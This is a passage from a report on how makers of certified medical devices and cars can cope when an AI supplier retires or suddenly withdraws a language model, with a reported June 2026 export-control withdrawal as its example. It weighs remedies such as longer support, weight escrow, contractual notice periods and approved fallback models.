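Anthropic recommends Claude Opus 5.5 as the replacement, but neither maker could have tested it at the start. Anthropic has committed not to retire Opus 5.5 before 22 September 2027, and these commitments appear to run for one year from launch, which would put the launch in September 2026. In May, the newest Opus model available to the European maker would have been Opus 4.7, which Anthropic could retire as early as 16 April 2027. To be ready by then, the maker would have had to begin the next swap on 3 August 2026, while the notified body was still reviewing this one.

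Even a swap that needs no outside approval takes 116 days on these assumptions, almost twice Anthropic's notice period. The maker would have had to start on 28 September. OpenAI's usual six months' notice would be enough for that swap and nearly enough for the 201-day American timeline, but not for the 256-day European one.

A maker that waits for the retirement email will therefore start the work too late. It should plan from the earliest possible retirement date, which Anthropic and Microsoft publish long in advance. The maker then knows how soon it could need a new model, but not which one. Microsoft names the official replacement only 90 to 120 days before retirement, because a better one might appear after an earlier choice.

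### The withdrawal of June 2026

A supplier may also have to withdraw a model without notice. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals' access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't verify its users' nationality at scale, so it shut off both models worldwide, according to *America’s AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), Small Wars Journal's summary of an article by Alan Rozenshtein. The government had not published the order, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Both models returned on 1 July, Lawfare reported in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026).

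Rozenshtein writes in Lawfare that this was the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. He argues that the government has great power over such models but no coherent legal framework for using it. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) reports that the order worried developers and their customers.

None of these accounts mentions a medical device or vehicle that lost its model, and there probably wasn't one. Anthropic's retirement schedule suggests that it launched both models on 9 June, three days before the order. A maker could hardly have tested either model and obtained approval in that time. A similar order against a model that had been on sale for a year could leave certified products without their model.

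The withdrawal lasted 19 days. A maker that started work on a replacement on the first day would still have been testing it when the original came back. The maker could have switched off the function and waited if patients could get the same advice elsewhere, but if they relied on the device every day, it would have had to choose between an outage and a barely tested model. Article 59 of the EU's Medical Device Regulation lets a national authority permit a device that hasn't completed its assessment if this serves public health or patient safety. An authority might use that power after a sudden withdrawal, but the maker would still need some evidence that the replacement was safe.

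A more precise order could have been worse for some patients. If Anthropic had been able to check nationality, a device in an American hospital might have worked for one nurse but not another, and European hospitals might have lost it altogether.

### Which remedies would work?

**Longer support** would help most with planned retirements. A year's notice would cover the European timeline even with five three-week pauses, as long as a suitable successor was already available when the year began. Some customers can already buy extra time. OpenAI sometimes offers dedicated capacity after a shutdown, and AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* describes a period of extended access for older Bedrock models before their end date. Microsoft does not extend retirement dates, but it schedules fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o to run until October 2027, long after the base model retires.

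Product makers would probably have to pay for longer support, because old models take up computing capacity, which is Anthropic's stated reason for retiring them. Their products would also keep old faults for longer. Support promises wouldn't have helped in June 2026, because a supplier must obey a government order whatever it has promised its customers.

Under an escrow arrangement, a third party would hold a copy of the weights and release it if the supplier stopped offering the model. Anthropic has committed to preserving its models' weights and hopes to make old models available again at some point. To keep a device running, however, someone would also need the hardware and software to serve the weights, and the device's maker would have to test that arrangement in advance. Few suppliers are likely to give an outsider their most valuable asset to satisfy a small customer.

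Escrow might also fail under an export order. Rozenshtein notes that the Biden administration briefly put model weights on the export control list before President Trump rescinded the rule. If a future order covered weights, sending an escrowed copy to a European device maker could breach it. A maker that already runs open weights on its own servers would be much safer from a sudden cut-off.

Preserved weights could be more useful for investigating injuries. The NHS guidance notes that a developer needs the exact inputs and outputs from the incident. If the supplier agreed to run those inputs through the retired model, the maker could find out whether the dangerous answer was rare or typical for the model. This would take a few hours of computing, and the supplier wouldn't have to share the weights.

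**A contractual duty to give notice** is the most direct answer to silent changes. The contract should forbid the supplier from substituting another model under the same name and specify who receives the notice. Microsoft emails the owner of the customer's subscription, who may work in IT and know nothing about the device's approval. OpenAI gave three months' notice for GPT-4o, which is a reason to set the notice period in a signed agreement instead of relying on a published policy.

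Many interfaces return the name of the model that produced each answer, so a maker can set its product to reject answers with an unfamiliar model name. This check fails if the supplier swaps the model but keeps reporting the old name, and it can't detect a changed filter, so the maker still needs to repeat a fixed set of tests.

Makers could prepare for review faster if suppliers shared their test results. If a supplier published how often its old and new models flattered users, refused safe requests or gave in to pressure, makers could focus their tests on the behaviours that had changed. Suppliers could use the FDA's proposed master files to give this evidence to the regulator, though makers might not see it. The review itself would take just as long unless the assessors accepted the supplier's results.

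**An approved fallback model** is the only one of these remedies that could keep the product's model-based functions running if the model were suddenly withdrawn. The maker would test two models from the start and get approval for both. If one were withdrawn, the maker could switch to the other within hours. In the United States, the FDA could authorise the second model in a predetermined change control plan. The main objection to using such plans for future models wouldn't apply, because the fallback would already exist and the FDA could examine its test results.

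In June 2026 an older Claude model would have been a good enough fallback, since the order named only the two newest. A model from another supplier, or one on the maker's own servers, would also protect against a dispute or outage that affected everything Anthropic sells. The maker would have to replace the fallback whenever it was retired, and should avoid choosing a main model and a fallback with similar end dates. It would also need to use the fallback regularly, because Bedrock customers who go 15 days without using a model that is due for retirement may lose access to it.

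Some products can keep working without a language model. UpDoc could keep calculating doses during an outage if its on-screen forms work without the model, which the public documents don't make clear. The maker would first have to check that patients still reported their symptoms when they weren't asked in conversation. A car's voice assistant is easier to replace because the driver can use the buttons.
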